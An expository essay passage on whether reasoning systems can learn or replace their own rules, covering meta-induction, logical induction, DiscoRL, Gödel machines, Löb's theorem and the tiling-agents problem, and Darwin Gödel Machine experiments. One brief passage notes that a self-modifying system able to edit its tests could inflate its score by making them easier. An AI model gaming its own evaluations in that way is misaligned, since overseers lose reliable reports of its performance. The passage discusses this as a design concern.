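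His example is an agent in a corridor. It believes that the corridor has four cells, and it wants to stand in the one at the right-hand end. Then it discovers that there are five. The best map that the program found in ten runs was approximately this:

| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right-hand end of the new corridor corresponds to the right-hand end of the old one, so the agent goes where we would expect.

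The answer is less obvious for other goals. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in old cell 3, which was both one step from the right-hand end and two steps from the left-hand end. In the new corridor these are different places, cells 4 and 3. De Blanc's map gives cell 4 the full value and cell 3 about half. This would disappoint a designer who had meant "two steps from the left", but the old model didn't specify which position was intended.

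De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. It also requires the agent's sensors and possible actions to stay the same. More importantly for Pearson's argument, the method applies only once the agent has the better model. An astronomical system that records one colour per star would still have to invent the class of variable stars before it could translate anything.

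AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal refers only to the rewards it receives, and their format never changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers usually want a machine to achieve something in the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for that.

### Euclid's geometry

Physicists have been through such a change. For about two thousand years, people described where things are in terms of Euclid's geometry. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant argued that this geometry was a precondition of experience. He thought that people can perceive outside objects only by placing them in space, and that this space must be Euclidean. On this view, no observation could count against Euclid, because every possible observation would already fit his geometry.

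General relativity, which Albert Einstein completed in 1915, dropped the assumption that space is flat. It explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, and in a curved space the angles of a triangle need not add up to 180 degrees. The theory predicts that light passing the edge of the sun bends by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice what Newton's gravity would produce in flat space. Astronomers who photographed stars near the sun during the 1919 eclipse obtained results closer to Einstein's figure than to Newton's.

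Astronomers used telescopes designed with Euclid's geometry to help show that physical space does not exactly follow that geometry. They could do this consistently because the difference between Euclid's geometry and the actual geometry of space is far too small to matter over the length of a telescope. An assumption can be false in general and still be accurate enough, in the cases where people rely on it, to help show that it is false.

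In *The Theory of Relativity and A Priori Knowledge* (1920), Hans Reichenbach, who later tried to vindicate induction, argued that Kant had combined two ideas in calling a principle "a priori". The first is that the principle is valid for all time, and the second is that it is constitutive, meaning that it helps determine what counts as an object or a measurement. Relativity refuted the first idea but not the second. To use a photograph of stars as evidence about geometry, a physicist still needs a principle that connects the mathematics to physical things, such as the principle that light in empty space follows the straightest available path. Physicists can't do without principles of this kind, but they can replace one with another. Reichenbach thought they could do so gradually, if the new principle approximately agrees with the old one wherever the old one had worked.

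Euclid's geometry was built in but turned out not to be final. Defenders of Kant can answer that he was describing how people perceive space, and that this perception may still be Euclidean whatever physicists discover about space near the sun. If so, people can't change the geometry of their perception, but they can change the geometry in their theories and use it to correct the errors of perception.

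The evidence did not force physicists to give up Euclid's geometry, either. Reichenbach pointed out in 1928 that we could keep it by supposing that an undetectable force stretches and shrinks all measuring rods alike. A machine whose code stored every position as three Euclidean coordinates could do something similar forever, recording each discrepancy as a force or a faulty reading. Einstein was able to do better partly because the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had described the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, about sixty years before physicists needed it.

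## Can a fixed rule learn better rules?

Einstein could replace Euclid's geometry because Riemann had already worked out an alternative, but a designer can't count on somebody supplying each replacement before the machine needs it. A compromise between YKY's and Pearson's positions is to fix one general rule and use it to learn more specific ones, such as how quickly to generalise or which of several predictors to trust.

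### Learning how quickly to generalise

Carnap's rule needs a value for λ, which sets how many observations it takes to outweigh the starting probabilities. A hierarchical Bayesian model treats λ as another unknown. It has lower-level hypotheses about particular things and higher-level hypotheses about what those things have in common, and Bayes' theorem updates both together.

The standard example uses bags of marbles. Suppose that every marble is black or white and that a system draws ten from each bag. At the lower level, it estimates the share of black marbles in each bag. At the upper level, it compares two hypotheses about bags in general, which start with even odds:

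- Each bag is nearly all one colour, so λ = 0.2.
- Each bag is a mixture, so λ = 20.

The first bag yields ten black marbles. Carnap's rule gives this result a probability of about 0.385 when λ is 0.2 and about 0.0046 when λ is 20, so the odds favour single-coloured bags by 83 to 1. Ten white marbles from a second bag raise the odds to about 7,000 to 1. The system then draws one black marble from a third bag and calculates a 92 percent probability that the next marble from that bag is black. Without the draws from the first two bags, the probability would have been 72 percent. If each of those bags had yielded five marbles of each colour, it would have been 53 percent.

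The system has learned from other bags how much to conclude from a single marble. The same method could set Wang's "personality parameter", which has the same role as λ in his formula for expectation. But the designer still chose the two values of λ and how to group the marbles into bags. Like Carnap's rule, the system ignores the order of the marbles, so it could never learn that the colours alternate.

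### Learning what a cause is

In *Learning a Theory of Causality*, Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2010) applied this approach to something much more abstract, the human sense of cause and effect. They asked whether an ideal Bayesian learner could acquire it from evidence, though many psychologists had assumed it was innate.

Their model has three levels. The bottom level consists of events, the values of four variables in each trial of a system. The middle level is a diagram for each system, showing which variables depend on which. The top level is a theory of causality, a set of laws that every diagram must obey.

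The correct theory gives a special role to interventions, which are variables set from outside the system, such as a switch that a person flips. An intervention depends on nothing else in the system and directly affects at most one other variable. The learner started with a meaningless predicate, A, and had to find the laws that make A mean "intervention". It chose among 691 theories, each made of up to five laws from a list of eleven, and gave them all the same prior probability. Some of the laws were useless, including one under which no variable ever depends on another. The learner could also observe two features of each variable. In the main test, one marked every intervention and the other was irrelevant.

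The researchers ran the model 100 times on data from 50 systems that obeyed the correct theory. In most runs, the learner identified the theory with fewer than 30 observations per system, before it had worked out most of the diagrams. By about 60 observations per system, it found diagrams as well as a learner that had the correct theory from the start. Goodman and colleagues call this the "blessing of abstraction". It occurs because all 50 systems provide evidence about the theory, while the direct evidence about a diagram comes from one system. When the researchers concentrated the observations in five systems, learning was very slow.

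Hard-coding the notion of cause would therefore have helped this learner little. However, its designers hard-coded Bayesian inference, the logical language, the eleven laws, and the assumption that dependence has a direction and is never circular. The learner also learned extremely slowly without an observable feature that helped to identify interventions, although features that marked only half of them worked almost as well as a perfect one. Goodman and colleagues compare these features to simple innate detectors, such as the feeling of having done something oneself, and call their position a "minimal nativism".

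The list also always included the correct theory. A heater and a thermostat affect each other, so a diagram of them contains a loop unless it separates earlier states from later ones. Given such a system, the learner could become confident in the least inaccurate of its 691 theories even though none was correct, just as the coin system in the previous section became confident that the frequency of heads was 0.6.

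### Weighting methods by their record

A hierarchical model can select only among hypotheses that assign probabilities to the data. Meta-induction, which the philosopher Gerhard Schurz has advocated since the 2000s, can combine predictions from any source, including programs, human experts and horoscopes, because it relies only on their past success. Meta-induction resembles Pearson's economy of programs, except that its rule for rewarding success is explicit.

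The simplest version copies whichever method has the best record so far, and it can fail badly. Suppose one method always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and the events are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. If the system copies the first method whenever the two are tied, it predicts 0, 1, 0, 1 and is wrong every time, although each method is right half the time.

A weighted average avoids this. Ortner (2022), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction*, describes the version that Schurz favours:

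1. Give each of N methods the same weight.
2. Predict the weighted average of their predictions.
3. Score each method's loss between 0 and 1, for example as the distance between its prediction and the event.
4. Multiply each method's weight by e^(−η × loss), rescale the weights to add up to 1, and return to step 2.

The number η is a learning rate. The guarantee requires a convex loss function, meaning that the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses. If the designer knows the number of rounds T in advance and sets η to √(8 ln N / T), the system's regret relative to the best method is at most

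√((T/2) ln N)

For 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.136 and the bound is √(500 × 2.303), or about 34 units of loss, which is 0.034 per round. With a million methods, the bound would rise only to 83. It holds for every sequence of events, including one that an opponent designs to defeat the system. With logarithmic loss, the regret does not grow with T, for the same reason as in Solomonoff's mixture.

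### Does meta-induction answer Hume?

Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* reconstructs Schurz's answer to Hume in two steps. The first is a theorem that a weighted average of the available methods' predictions does nearly as well as the best method. The second is the observation that scientific induction has so far predicted better than its rivals. A system that weights methods by their record will therefore follow scientific induction. This argument avoids Hume's circle because the theorem does not assume that the future resembles the past.

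But a method can do nearly as well as the best available one and still do badly. Suppose that all ten methods are versions of Carnap's rule with different values of λ, and the events are the alternating signal. Each method loses about 500 units in 1,000 rounds, and so does their weighted average. The guarantee holds, but the predictions are no better than guesses. If somebody adds an eleventh method, "predict the opposite of the last digit", the average loses at most about 36 units. The theorem doesn't help anyone find that method. Schurz himself accepts that an optimal method may be only the best of several bad ones, and Ortner remarks that such bounds are more about keeping track of the best expert than about learning.

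Past success also doesn't settle Goodman's puzzle about "grue". If one method predicts that emeralds will stay green and another that they will be grue, the two make identical predictions until time T, so their weights are equal after a million emeralds. The average then gives a 50 percent chance that the first emerald examined after T will be green. The system quickly learns which method was right, but most people would say it should have favored that method beforehand. Schurz assumes that the events are already described in suitable terms, which Sterkenburg considers a weak response.

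Sterkenburg thinks the argument largely succeeds if "induction" means scientific method as a whole. Even then, it justifies following science only for now, since a rival could overtake it. Science's lead must also be large enough to outweigh its many rivals combined. In a 2019 sequel, he argues that Schurz needs a guarantee that still holds as people keep adding methods to the pool of strategies. Schurz has proved a version for pools that grow more slowly than exponentially.

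Wolpert (2021) raises a different objection in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*. His theorems compare the expected performance of learners considered separately, and he says that many "free lunches" exist once we consider how their errors are related. In his view, meta-induction is just one of these. This explains why the two sets of theorems are compatible. If every sequence of digits is equally likely, each method has an expected loss of half a unit per round and so does their average, as Wolpert's theorems require, but the average still can't do much worse than the best of the methods it combines.

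Hume asked for a reason to think that induction's conclusions will be true, or at least probable, and meta-induction does not supply one. But designers often face the narrower question of how to choose among the available methods, and meta-induction answers that question well.

### Betting on unproved statements

A general reasoning system also has to make guesses about mathematics, such as what a long calculation will produce. Ordinary probability theory does not allow such guesses, because if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without doing the calculation.

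*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable method for assigning probabilities to statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. It treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day, a separate program adds newly proved statements to a list. The market's traders are also programs, each with a strategy for which shares to buy or sell at given prices. The algorithm combines the strategies of a growing number of traders into a single trader and finds prices at which that trader has almost nothing to gain. Such prices always exist because the amounts a strategy buys or sells must change gradually as prices change.

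A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. We calculate both under every assignment of "true" and "false" to statements that is consistent with what has been proved so far. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Once the proof appeared, every further share would bring a guaranteed profit of 50 cents, so this market would fail the criterion.

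It follows that the price of each statement eventually settles. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60 and back, a trader could buy low and sell high, earning at least 20 cents each time. The final prices are also consistent with each other and with everything provable.

Another guarantee concerns patterns that nobody has proved. If the digits of π are unpredictable to every method that runs as fast as the market, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. If an efficient method for predicting them existed, some trader would use it, and prices would have to adjust until that trader could no longer profit. The traders are thus rules for guessing, and the market's fixed rule determines how much influence each one has.

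Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses computing time inefficiently and has no way to prioritize questions. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor. The algorithm is slow partly because it must check how much each trader could lose, and 30 independent unproved statements already give about a billion combinations of true and false to consider. A designer can make it faster by allowing only simpler traders, but it will then miss more patterns.

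The algorithm's method of deduction is also fixed in advance. It uses the classical rules for "and", "or" and "not", and it accepts every statement on the list of proved statements. If a bug put a false statement on that list, the algorithm would treat it as true from then on.

### Learning rules discovered by machine

In the methods so far, people specified the form of the fixed rule and could prove something about it. Researchers in reinforcement learning have instead used machines to search for an update rule, the learning rule that determines how an agent changes its behaviour after acting and receiving rewards. Q-learning, for example, is an update rule that a person designed.

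Oh (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, reported an early success, a rule learned entirely on toy tasks that still achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari video games. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, described a much stronger system, DiscoRL, in the journal *Nature*. Its update rule is a neural network called the meta-network, which starts with random numbers and so begins as a random rule. The search repeats these steps:

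1. Many agents play different games, and all of them learn by using the same meta-network.
2. The software measures how well they perform after learning.
3. It calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have improved that performance, and makes the change.

The agents also make predictions whose meaning isn't set in advance, so the search can discover what is worth predicting. Some of these turned out to forecast large rewards and how uncertain the agent's choices would soon be.

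The researchers discovered one rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), its interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of the results) on those games was 13.86, higher than earlier human-designed rules. Testing on the games used for discovery favours the discovered rule, so results on new games matter more. Oh and colleagues found that Disco57 also performed well in games not used to discover it, some with very different images and controls. A second rule, Disco103, discovered using a larger and more varied set of 103 games, performed even better.

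All those games have a single learner. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) tested Disco103 in teams whose other members were also learning, and compared it with MAPPO, a human-designed rule for teams. In a short navigation task, a team with a Disco103 agent improved its score by 1.07. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the score was 0.12 lower than before training. The partner had therefore learned to compensate for an agent that had become slightly worse. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook MAPPO by 0.087 in team score and by 0.133 in improvement with unfamiliar partners.

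Disco103 had a clearer advantage in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. MAPPO scored 18.49 with its training partner but only 2.99 with unfamiliar partners, because it had learned rigid habits that led to collisions. Disco103 scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners. Its collision rate was 13 percent, compared with MAPPO's 28 percent.

Automated search thus produced a learning rule that can beat good hand-designed ones, even in some settings unlike those it was discovered in. Luo and Li also found that Disco103 does not account for how its own learning changes what its partner learns next. This did not matter in games with one learner, because the game stays the same however the agent changes. MAPPO, which is hand-designed, ignores the same effect, so the automated search kept an assumption that human designers had also made.

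People still chose the training games, the kind of network, the measure of success and the method for improving the meta-network. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had rarely compared methods for the search itself. *GREMLIN* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce the human contribution by replacing DiscoRL's games with 16 environments generated by random neural networks. The researchers still had to select those 16, and it is unclear whether longer training on such environments would produce a competitive rule.

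### Moving the fixed part up a level

In each of these methods, a designer could let the system learn the part that is still fixed, but another fixed procedure would have to do that learning. According to Sterkenburg, a basic lesson of machine learning is that every learner needs restrictive assumptions, and adding levels does not remove that need. A system that rewrites its own code raises the question of whether the top level has to stay fixed while the system runs.

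Moving up a level can still make the fixed part less likely to be wrong. If a system fixes λ at 20, it assumes that bags are mixtures. If it chooses between 0.2 and 20, it assumes only that one of the two values fits, which is true whenever 20 fits and also whenever 0.2 does. A designer who is fairly sure of one prediction method can protect against error in the same way, by combining it with a rival. Over 1,000 rounds, this adds at most about 19 units of loss if the preferred method was right, and it could prevent hundreds if it was wrong.

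Disco103 does not offer this protection. It replaced the hand-designed rules instead of keeping them as options, so it can do worse than they do in settings unlike its training games. Its assumptions are also harder to find. Anyone who sees "λ = 2" in a program can ask whether 2 is a good choice. Disco103 has no hand-written line that makes it ignore how its partner learns, and Luo and Li used more than 1,800 training and evaluation runs to study how it behaves with teammates.

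An error at the top also affects more of what the system believes. A false assumption about all bags of marbles distorts every prediction, not just those about one bag. The wide range of evidence that makes abstract learning fast does not correct such an error if the truth is not among the options the system can consider. A predictive check could expose the error, but someone would have to think of the right test or give the system a way to find it.

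## Can a system judge and replace all of its own rules?

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program with no permanently fixed top level. It can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving from its current axioms that the change will raise its expected utility. Utility is usually total future reward, though the designer can choose any goal that a formula can express. Schmidhuber thanks a Will Pearson, among others, for comments, and this is probably the Pearson who argued with YKY.

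### How a Gödel machine changes itself

The initial software has two parts that run side by side. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. The designer gives it axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software itself, the ways the environment may respond, and the utility function, along with the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. The rules of inference, such as modus ponens, are a list in memory. The search then works as follows:

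1. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. In phase i, a program with prior probability P gets 2^i × P steps, so one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 gets about one step in phase 10 and about 1,000 in phase 20.
2. Each small program can add an axiom to its proof, apply a rule of inference to two earlier lines, or enter the current contents of some part of memory as an observed fact. It can also propose a replacement for the machine's software.
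3. A checking routine tests whether the last line of the proof states that switching to the replacement now gives higher utility than continuing with the present software.
4. If it does, the machine runs the replacement, which can overwrite everything except a few items that the hardware controls, such as the clock.

"Continuing with the present software" includes any better replacements the searcher might find later, so a successful proof shows that waiting for a better replacement isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is globally optimal, provided that its axioms are consistent. Some proofs should be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes only a moment to install, the machine can prove that the rewrite is worth making without calculating the exact benefit. The machine might delete its proof searcher in a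 world where all reward comes from pressing one lever as fast as possible.

### The first axioms judge the first change

No part of this software is locked, but the original axioms and utility function determine whether the first change happens. The machine can adopt a new utility function only if the switch is an improvement under the old one. It could delete modus ponens from its list, but only after finding a proof, and that proof might well use modus ponens. Schmidhuber's example of changing the axioms is replacing or supplementing them with theorems that follow from them, which speeds up the search but adds no assumptions.

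A false axiom can therefore survive and do damage. Schmidhuber allows an environment axiom that the latest input always identifies the state of the environment, which resembles the assumption that hurt the Q-learner in Pong. A machine playing Pong with that axiom could prove that storing older inputs wastes memory, and then delete the code that stores them. Its proof would be valid and its axioms consistent, but it would play worse.

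An observation might also contradict an axiom. The machine enters observations into its proofs as facts, so with classical logic it could then prove anything, including "this replacement is an improvement". Schmidhuber points out that axioms about probabilities avoid some of these contradictions, because an event with a probability of 99 percent can still fail to happen. But the machine is then like a Bayesian system whose hypotheses are all false, and it may never detect the error.

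A machine that rewrites itself is still subject to the limits on computable learners. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats the proof searcher and the programs it proposes as changing data that one fixed program can simulate, as long as the machine's resources are computable. Putnam's diagonal argument then applies to a Gödel machine that predicts digits, however it rewrites itself.

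### Löb's theorem

The machine also faces a limit on what it can prove about itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes consistent axioms, so a Gödel machine cannot prove from those axioms that the theorem applies to it.

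In 1955 the logician Martin Löb generalized Gödel's result. Let T be a system of this kind and P any statement. The sentence "if T proves P, then P is true" asserts that T is reliable about P. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this sentence only if it can already prove P. Gödel's result is the case where P is "0 = 1".

The proof resembles Curry's paradox, with "T proves" in place of "is true". Gödel showed how to construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P". We can then argue as follows:

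1. Suppose that T proves L. A machine can check proofs in T, and T can describe that check, so T also proves that it proves L. By modus ponens, T proves P.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves P".
3. Together with our assumption, this gives T a proof of "if T proves L, then P".
4. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. By step 1, T proves P.

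### Why a system that needs proof cannot approve its successor

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed how this affects a system that builds its own replacement. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that in a purely logical system, trusting a successor means proving that the successor's conclusions will be true. Löb's theorem hinders such a proof, so the difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

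Suppose that the packing house's sorting machine may move its arm only after proving in T that the move will not crush an apple. An engineer offers a faster program that uses the same T and follows the same rule. Before installing it, the old program has to prove that the new one is safe:

1. The old program reads the new program's code and proves that it will make a move only if T proves that the move is safe.
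2. The old program now has to conclude that the moves themselves are safe. To do this it needs the sentence "if T proves that this move is safe, then it is safe", for moves that it has not examined. By Löb's theorem, T proves that sentence only for moves that it can already prove safe.

The old program could examine every possible move in advance, but then it would hardly need a faster successor. Otherwise, it has to reject a successor that meets exactly the standard it applies to itself. It has the same difficulty with its own future decisions, because the program running tomorrow is also a successor.

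A Gödel machine faces this obstacle whenever the value of a rewrite depends on proofs that the new version has yet to find. Schmidhuber answers a related worry by saying that a proof that a change is useful covers all the later changes it leads to. He is right about what the proof would establish, but that doesn't show that the machine can find one.

### Ways round the obstacle

One solution is to give the old program a stronger system than the new one. Let T₁ be T plus an axiom stating that whatever T proves is true. A program that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T₁. Each replacement must therefore reason with a weaker system than the program it replaces. A designer who wants ten replacements has to start with ten extra layers of axioms, and the final program can't approve any successor by this method.

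Another option is to require only that the replacement be no worse than continuing with the current program, which Schmidhuber offers as an alternative to strict improvement. If the sorting machine can prove that the new program would make the same moves as the current one in the same situations, it can accept the new program without proving that those moves are safe. But this argument covers only replacements that behave like the original, which excludes most of the changes Pearson wanted.

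The third is to accept less than proof. Löb's theorem is about what a system can prove, so it does not prevent a system from being 99 percent confident in its successor's reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who did not show that such systems would preserve their properties. The paper sketches results of that kind for agents that choose actions by expected utility. Logical induction is one way to assign the probabilities such a system needs for unproved mathematical statements.

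This seems the most practical of the three, but small risks add up. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the system, a million rewrites have a 63 percent chance of ruining it at least once.

### Replacement judged by tests

Engineers who have built self-modifying programs have mostly given up on proof and used tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read and edit software. It had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. They let it rewrite its own code over 80 rounds:

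1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent study the records of its own test results, propose a new feature and write it into its code.
3. Test the offspring on ten programming tasks, then on more if it does well enough.
4. Add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. One improvement let the agent view selected lines of a file and replace specific text, instead of always handling the whole file. Another had it attempt a task several times and use a language model to choose the best attempt. The changes also helped when the agent ran on a newer model than the one used during the search. With that model, the original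 agent solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5 percent.

The archive mattered because two of the final version's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. A system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them. The agent did worse when Zhang and colleagues removed the archive or stopped improved versions from writing the next ones.

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, the language model, the tests and the procedure for choosing parents stayed fixed, as did a handwritten procedure for turning test results into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) made that last procedure editable. Its system added a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance. It learned to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and to write reward functions for training a simulated robot. On new papers, its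 predictions were right 71 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a version whose procedure people had adapted by hand, though the difference was not statistically significant. With the improvement procedure fixed, the median score was zero, because the first agent did not give its answers in the required format and most runs never corrected this.

Better improvement procedures also worked on a new subject, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The original procedure typically produced no improvement in 50 attempts, while procedures developed on papers and robots produced substantial improvements.

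In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, changed how the search uses its archive. They found that an agent's test score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, so their system judges an agent by the results of its whole line of descent. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), they proved that under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of how well an agent's descendants will do would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine, but a real system has only an estimate based on the descendants it has tested.

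*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave the agent more evidence for each change. The agent could compare its attempts at different tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another lineage. Both systems started from the same agent and used the same model and number of tests.

| System | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
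| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot, all tasks | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Hyperagents | robot rewards (score out of 1) | 0.060 | 0.372 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |

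The last four rows come from Liu and colleagues' comparison. The systems in the rows above used other language models, so their scores are not comparable with these four. The five-point gap between the two systems on SWE-bench is a difference of three tasks, which could easily be chance. The gap on Polyglot is much larger.

### What a test assumes

A system that keeps a change because it passed a test is using induction, since the test covers only a sample of cases. It also tends to overestimate the candidate that scores best. If 80 programs each had an even chance of solving each of 60 tasks, the best of them would typically score about 65 percent by luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 38 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search but 30.7 percent on the full set, and choosing the top scorer probably explains part of the difference.

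A change can also help on one kind of task and not on another. The Huxley-Gödel agent that gained 27 points on Polyglot fell from 16.7 to 13.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems that it had not trained on. That drop is small enough to be chance, but the result shows no sign that the gain carried over. The Mendel agent reached 26.7 percent on the same problems.

These systems thus fix in advance what makes a changed rule better than the old one, a question Pearson left open. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues ran some early experiments that let the system improve how it chooses parents, but even there the tests stayed the same. A system that could edit its tests could raise its score by making them easier. In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be worth keeping one part of such a system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate the rest and halt it.

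### Did any rule of inference change?

Most of the changes were to tools. A program that can replace a single piece of text is more convenient, but it draws the same conclusions from the same beliefs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another system, Live-SWE-Agent, which changes itself while working on a task, again mainly by changing its tools.

Some changes do count as new inference rules. The paper-reviewing agent began with vague instructions, such as to be rigorous, and ended up with a sequence of stages, checklists and explicit rules for accepting or rejecting a paper. These lead from beliefs about the paper's parts to a belief about the whole. Choosing among several attempts at a coding task is similar. These rules are for particular subjects, much like the specialised reasoners that Cyc's developers wrote, except that the system wrote them itself.

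The general rules did not change. A frozen language model applied each checklist to each paper, and the code editing could not alter how that model generalises or which inferences it accepts. The experiments therefore support Pearson's view that a system can usefully write its own methods, but they did not test YKY's claim about deduction, induction and abduction.

### Rebuilding the ship at sea

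Both kinds of system use some of their present rules to judge a new one. Philosophers have long argued that people must do the same. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared us to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it apart in a dry dock. They can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it.

Nelson Goodman, who invented "grue", described how the repairs might go. As *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes him, we amend a rule if it "yields an inference we are unwilling to accept", and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. If the packing house's rule would have us ignore a yellow apple in plain view, we change the rule. A gambler who thinks tails is due after five heads may instead give up the inference when he sees that it conflicts with the rules of probability. *Virtuously Circular*, a dissertation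 on the method, opens with a passage in which Goodman admits that this looks "flagrantly circular". He thought the agreement we reach between rules and inferences is the only justification either needs.

Philosophers call that agreement reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* extends it to everything a person believes, so that a rule of inference is justified if it coheres with their other beliefs after due reflection and revision.

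But the gambler might reflect carefully, decide that he is more confident about tails than about the rules of probability, and amend the rules. The philosopher Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett used the gambler's fallacy to show that people can reach reflective equilibrium with a bad rule, and Stich later argued that we should reject reflective equilibrium as a test of good reasoning. Paul Thagard, another critic, proposed judging rules by how well they help us achieve our goals, which is close to what the Darwin Gödel Machine does. But we then need a rule for predicting from past results which methods will help us achieve those goals in future.

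Defenders such as Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, reply that the method demands more than coherence. One common further requirement is that some of our starting judgements must be credible in their own right. This would exclude many bad equilibria, but it relies on our starting point being reasonably good.

In a 2008 essay, *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky defends using our own rules of reasoning to revise those rules. He begins with Hume's problem of induction, and adds that if we appeal to Occam's razor, we then have to ask why we should trust it. He answers that we can examine our rules only with the mind we have, so we should examine them as critically as we can and exempt none, including the ones we use for criticism. Some readers objected that if we may stop at something unjustified, we could stop anywhere. He disagrees, because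 a rule can fail by our own standards only if we keep questioning it.

### The reasoner who distrusts induction

Yudkowsky also imagines minds that expect the opposite of whatever has happened so far. Asked why they keep using a method that has never worked, they answer that it has never worked before. Their answer has the same structure as Norton's example, in which a rule approves itself because it has usually failed. Working through the example with numbers shows how completely the rule agrees with itself.

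Carnap's rule with λ = 2 can be reversed so that the more often something has happened, the less probable it becomes. After 1,000 sunrises and no failures, a reasoner using the reversed rule assigns a probability of 1,001/1,002, or 99.9 percent, to the sun not rising tomorrow. It made the same kind of prediction after each earlier sunrise and was wrong all 999 times. When it applies the rule to this record to judge whether the rule will work tomorrow, it gets 1,000/1,001, also 99.9 percent, so its confidence in the rule matches its confidence in the prediction. Someone using the ordinary rule finds the same agreement, with a 99.9 percent probability that the sun will rise and a 99.9 percent probability that the rule will succeed again.

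The reasoner doesn't violate the laws of probability either, because any method that assigns the possible next events probabilities that sum to 1 defines a consistent set of beliefs about whole sequences. So we can't use coherence to choose between the two rules. Making the reasoner self-modifying wouldn't help either. A Gödel machine whose environment axioms were anti-inductive could prove that switching to ordinary induction would lower its expected utility. An anti-inductive version of the Darwin Gödel Machine would choose the parents with the worst scores, because its rule would predict that they would do best next time.

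The reversed rule makes sense in some settings. If someone draws 20 red cards in a row from a well-shuffled standard 52-card pack, without putting them back, the probability that the next card is red is only 6/32, or about 19 percent. Whether past successes make another more or less likely depends on the process that produces them.

A reasoner that considers both rules can correct itself. Suppose it starts by giving Carnap's rule and the reversed rule equal weight, then updates the weights by Bayes' theorem. Ten sunrises in a row have a probability of 1/11 under the first rule and 1 in 39,916,800 under the second, so after seeing them the reasoner favours ordinary induction by 3,628,800 to 1. Ten sunrises are enough to overcome even a million-to-one initial preference for the reversed rule. The reasoner in Yudkowsky's story gives ordinary induction zero weight, so no number of sunrises can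 raise it.

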